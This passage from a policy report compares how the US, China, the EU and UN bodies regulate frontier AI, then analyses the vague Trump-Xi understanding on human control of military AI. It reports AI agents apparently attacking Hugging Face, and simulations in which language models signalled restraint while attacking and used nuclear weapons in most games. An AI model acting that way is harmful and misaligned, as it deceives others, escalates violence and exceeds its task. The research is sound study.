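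A 90% pass mark makes sense for offensive or politically awkward answers, each of which does limited harm. It would be useless for biological weapons, because someone who was refused could ask again. If a model helped with one request in ten, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting help at least once.

The registration rule also leaves out models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore develop a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. The wording doesn't make clear whether the rule covers a company that publishes weights only for users abroad, although most foreign concern about Chinese models is about open weights.

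Chinese officials enforce the content rules. The internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign's targets included tools for imitating people's faces and voices, as well as unregistered services. New rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. The draft rules had required providers to step in when a user talked of suicide.

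China has begun to address more extreme dangers, though so far mostly through guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document that a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could escape human control and that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI mainly commits the state to supporting research and improving risk monitoring. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

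China's deadlines for reporting incidents are far shorter than American ones. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious network incident within one hour, and most other operators within four. An incident can count as serious if it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. The operator must send a full account within 30 days of resolving the incident.

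Those rules mainly concern damage to an operator's own network. It is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into an American company, since the developer's own network might be undamaged. Beijing could therefore learn within hours that an American agent had attacked a Chinese bank, but might not hear about a Chinese agent's attack on an American bank.

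In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. Two months later, several research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, so it has technical knowledge, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

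Beijing could combine this expertise with its existing power over companies. If the regulator added a test for dangerous abilities to the registration standard, every company offering a chatbot in China would have to pass it, and the change would probably not need a new law. The US government could not impose a similar requirement today.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act combines binding duties with inspection and large fines. It covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Most Chinese models of 2025 would fall below the Act's compute threshold for this category, but the European Commission can also designate models below it because of their abilities or reach.

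These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million in California. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

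The Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

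| | **US federal government** | **US states** | **China** | **European Union** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies that volunteer | In California and New York, mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Public AI services that could influence opinion; for incidents, network operators | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk |
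| **Testing** | Voluntary, often before release | Developers assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary | Required before public launch, mostly about content | Required; the Commission can run its own tests |
| **Incident deadline** | None | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. New York: 72 hours from 2027 | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | No fixed deadline in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
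| **Outside audit** | Promised in the Accord | Required in Illinois | No general duty to hire one; officials can examine the service | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| **Penalty** | None for breaking the Accord | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |

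OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the attack counted as a reportable incident everywhere, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July under the European code and by 4 August in California. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, would have fallen on 23 July. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have had four hours to report after noticing the attack, if the damage was large enough. Washington and Beijing would therefore gain little from copying each other's deadlines unless they first agreed that the developer of the attacking system has to report, as well as the victim.

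The EU's rules could help the United States and China even without an agreement between them. American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe must give the Commission the same kind of evidence about safety. Their governments could refer to those requirements and avoid appearing to accept each other's. But the Commission has been able to enforce these rules for only a few months, and a Chinese company that considered them too strict could stay out of the European market. An order to withdraw a model also cannot recall weights that its developer has already published.

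### International bodies

The United Nations lets every government take part, but it has no power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel has 40 experts, no more than two from the same country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do.

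The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, as did Paraguay, because it considered the panel an overreach by the UN. China supported the panel. Two Americans and two Chinese are members, so researchers from both countries can examine the same evidence even while their governments disagree about the panel. That could help the two governments reach similar views of the danger, although neither has to accept the panel's findings.

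The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly set its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Participants can compare national rules and suggest common definitions of terms such as "AI incident", but their conclusions are not binding. Because the US government is hostile to global governance of AI, countries are unlikely to negotiate limits on American companies there.

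China has also proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. Beijing wants it to coordinate rules and help developing countries obtain the technology. The original proposal did not give it the power to inspect or punish developers. The United States is unlikely to join, since it would be accepting China's leadership in the field where it most wants to stay ahead. The organisation could still matter to countries that use Chinese open-weight models and have no testing institute of their own.

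The national AI safety institutes have the most practical expertise. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, formed an international network. They have tested AI agents together in several languages, partly to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. In late 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The network can recommend testing methods, but only its members' governments can require companies to use them.

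China is not a member. Its association of research institutes could take part in joint tests without any change to Chinese law, though American officials would worry about showing a rival how they measure AI models' hacking and weapons abilities. A safer first exercise would use an open-weight model and harmless tasks. The institutes would run the same tests on their own computers and compare scores. If the scores differed, researchers could find out whether the cause was the settings, the language or the grading before the two governments had to argue over a dangerous model.

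## November 2026: the Shenzhen meeting and human control of military AI

Most rules and international bodies for frontier AI leave out armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI, though Beijing did not mention one in its account of the meeting.

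### What the two sides said

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

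Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted China's access to rented chips. They talked for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times (2026) reported, citing Xinhua. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated the point that day, again without mentioning armed forces.

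Trump said guardrails "on a minimal basis" were positive, but that "we didn't get into definitions". He told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

The next day Bessent described the military agreement to CNBC in three different ways. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part in every strike that an AI system proposed, while the last would let a commander order an offensive and leave software to choose every target in it. The last version would constrain either army very little, since no government is likely to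 start a major operation without a human decision.

VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Around the end of the month, the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that there were still no rules and no way of checking them. Udinmwen (2026) made a similar point on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

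In Shenzhen that week, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, so the sentence needed little negotiation, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Six days later, China and the Netherlands published a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, as United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI* reported. Beijing is evidently willing to sign a text on military AI, at least when it limits no weapons and gives the UN a role.

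### What counts as a major action

"Major" could refer to the size of an operation or to its consequences. A rule based on size would cover an air campaign but not a single drone, even though a drone that sank a coastguard ship near Taiwan could start a war. It could also miss a swarm of 1,000 drones if lawyers counted each attack separately. A rule based on consequences would cover both cases, but officers would have to predict the consequences before they knew whether the rule applied. If they relied on software that gave a false picture of the situation, they would probably misjudge the consequences too.

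Defensive weapons are another difficulty. A missile that skims the sea at 700 metres a second may come over a ship's horizon about 30 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 43 seconds to respond. Navies therefore have guns and interceptors that can fire automatically. Destroying an incoming missile would not normally count as a major action, but shooting down an airliner mistaken for a missile would. The two governments could exempt such defences if they agreed on what counts as defensive, but a system that protects a ship in a disputed strait may look offensive to the country on the other shore.

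### Deciding, approving and intervening

Bessent said that a human must be "involved", which could describe very different jobs.

| The human's role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides** | Weighs the evidence and chooses what to attack, perhaps with information from software | No attack |
| **Approves** | Accepts or rejects a target that the software has chosen | No attack |
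| **Can intervene** | Watches the system and may stop it | The attack goes ahead |

Military writers call a person who decides or approves "in the loop" and one who can only intervene "on the loop". The difference matters most when communications fail. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval must hold its fire, while one that needs only supervision can carry on with nobody able to stop it. Armies that expect jamming therefore have a strong reason to prefer drones that need only supervision.

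A commander may also give approval long before an attack. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars when they switch on. A person chooses the area and the type of target, perhaps hours earlier, but nobody chooses the particular radar. If that counts as human involvement, Bessent's rule would allow most of the autonomous weapons armies now want.

### American and Chinese policy

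The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

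China told a UN conference in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost none, because few armies want a weapon they cannot switch off. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend it at any time.

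The two policies are therefore more alike than their wording suggests. The American directive allows, after a review, a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. The Chinese paper would probably class the same drone as acceptable. Neither policy requires a human to approve each attack, so both militaries would have to change their policies to meet the strictest reading of Bessent's words.

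In February 2026 the US and China both declined to join a declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, and 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. The declaration wasn't binding, so joining would have constrained either government little.

### When approval becomes a formality

Even a strict rule on approval does not ensure that anyone thinks about the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

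Some Israeli intelligence officers say that humans approved every strike on targets picked by AI in Gaza but added little to the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. His sources said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a target, mainly to confirm it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently.

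A rough calculation shows why commanders might accept this. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. An officer who spends ten minutes checking each target against separate evidence catches 80% of the errors, so ten wrong targets get through, and the work takes about 167 hours. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target finishes in under six hours but catches only 10% of the errors, so 45 get through. An army using the slower check needs about 30 times as many officers to keep the same pace.

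More accurate software may not solve the problem. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, an officer may approve 200 good targets before meeting a bad one, and is less likely to be looking for it. In a 2024 study, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust the advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Training may therefore help, though the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not officers in combat.

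In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The crews had seconds to react and had been trained to trust the system. But human judgment can also be worse than the machine's. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed that the plane was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending to attack. A rule that keeps humans involved would have permitted the captain's decision to fire. He lacked time and an accurate report, which a promise about human control does not provide.

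### Language models in simulated crises

Liao also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Researchers have begun to produce some by putting language models in charge of imaginary states.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. It could signal restraint and still attack. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, in which an action went further than the model had chosen.

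At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful result for diplomats. GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost every game that had no fixed end, but in games with a known final turn it escalated sharply and won three quarters of the time. Testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

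In an earlier experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models each control eight countries in a simulation of 14 days. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in patterns that were hard to predict, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

Unlike those two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in the same position. In the study, 214 national security experts and several models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on the broad course of action but differed on individual decisions. The models' choices also changed little when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff that used such a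 model to rehearse how a particular Chinese or American leader would react could therefore be misled.

These findings do not predict how a real crisis would go. Payne ran only 21 games, and his instructions cast the models as leaders in a contest. A model may use a nuclear weapon more readily in what it treats as a game. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Most importantly, neither government proposes to let a chatbot command its forces. A model is more likely to write an assessment or rank options for an officer who has the final say. The experiments still bear on that use, because a model that never considers giving way may omit that option.

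### Why a breach would be hard to see

A drone that waits for human approval to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, because the difference is in its software, which its owner can change just before a battle. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each attack, but these would reveal how the army commands its forces, and the army could forge them. If a drone attacked a ship two seconds after spotting it, the timing would show that nobody had approved that target on the spot. The drone's owner could still reply that a commander had approved the whole class of targets beforehand.

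Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control shows how serious this is. If a software update can remove the need for approval at once, cheating is certain to succeed (*λ* = 1), and their condition for a state to keep its word becomes

*S* ≥ *G* − *k*

where *S* is the value of keeping the deal, *G* the gain from cheating and *k* its cost. The chance of detection has dropped out, since the cheat has its advantage before anyone can respond. With the values from the earlier example (*S* = 20, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1), the state breaks its promise even if detection is certain. It keeps the promise only if the deal is worth at least 59.

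The Lima promise on nuclear weapons could work without inspection because *G* was close to zero. For conventional weapons, *G* depends on whether war has begun. During peacetime patrols, an army gains little by letting its drones fire without approval, and it would lose a good deal if one of them started a war. Once a war has begun, faster attacks may decide a battle, and the two sides have little goodwill left to lose. An understanding on human control is therefore most likely to hold before the fighting starts, when an accidental clash could still be contained.

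### Whether an unwritten understanding is worth having

The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, but it has a weaker basis. The American and Chinese summaries of the Lima meeting included the same point about nuclear weapons. After Shenzhen, only the American side described an agreement on military decisions, and its account came from the Treasury secretary, who does not command any forces. A public declaration can bind a state, as France's did in 1974, but Trump admitted that the leaders did not discuss definitions, which makes it very hard to find clear terms or an intention to be bound.

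Both countries' armed forces are also moving toward more autonomous warfare. The United States plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and China's armed forces have made what they call "intelligentised" warfare a central aim. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. None of this breaks the understanding on its looser readings, under which it requires little of either country.

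The best argument for the agreement is that people inside each government can cite it. An American officer can point to it when arguing that a weapon should wait for approval, and a diplomat can do the same when asking Beijing what its own rules are. China would find it awkward to openly reject human control of major military actions, because it has told the UN for years that weapons should stay under human control. Political understandings have also changed military behaviour before. Bush and Gorbachev removed thousands of nuclear weapons in the early 1990s without a treaty. But each gave specific orders that the other could compare with what followed, and Trump and Xi have announced no such orders.

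The main danger of an understanding this vague is false confidence. If American commanders assume that a person approved every Chinese action, they may mistake a software error for a deliberate attack. The understanding could then make a misreading more likely in the situation it is meant to prevent. For now, it is best to treat the understanding as an American proposal that China has not rejected, and to plan as though the other side's systems may act without human approval.

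### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

The AI dialogue would be the natural place to turn the understanding into a written text. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September. In November, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a second session for the 27th and that officials were settling the agenda and participants. Ten days earlier, EconoTimes had found no announced date. Neither government seems to have published an account of a session on the 27th, so it is unclear whether it took place.

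Human control of weapons may not have come up at the Shenzhen meeting. Officials from trade and finance ministries run the AI talks, and the published aims concern the risks and benefits of AI in general. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in Caixin on 24 November, suggested a civilian subject for the next round: what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

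Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known preparations concern trade. A new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and its farm working group later met for two days in Beijing, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. AsiaOne reports that the leaders will probably have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng both sides may prefer to begin with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips.

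Neither government has announced a text on AI for the Miami summit. The smallest step beyond Shenzhen would be to include the same sentence on military decisions in both governments' readouts, as they did on nuclear weapons in Lima. The Lima sentence reportedly took more than a year to negotiate, and the Miami summit comes less than a month after Shenzhen.
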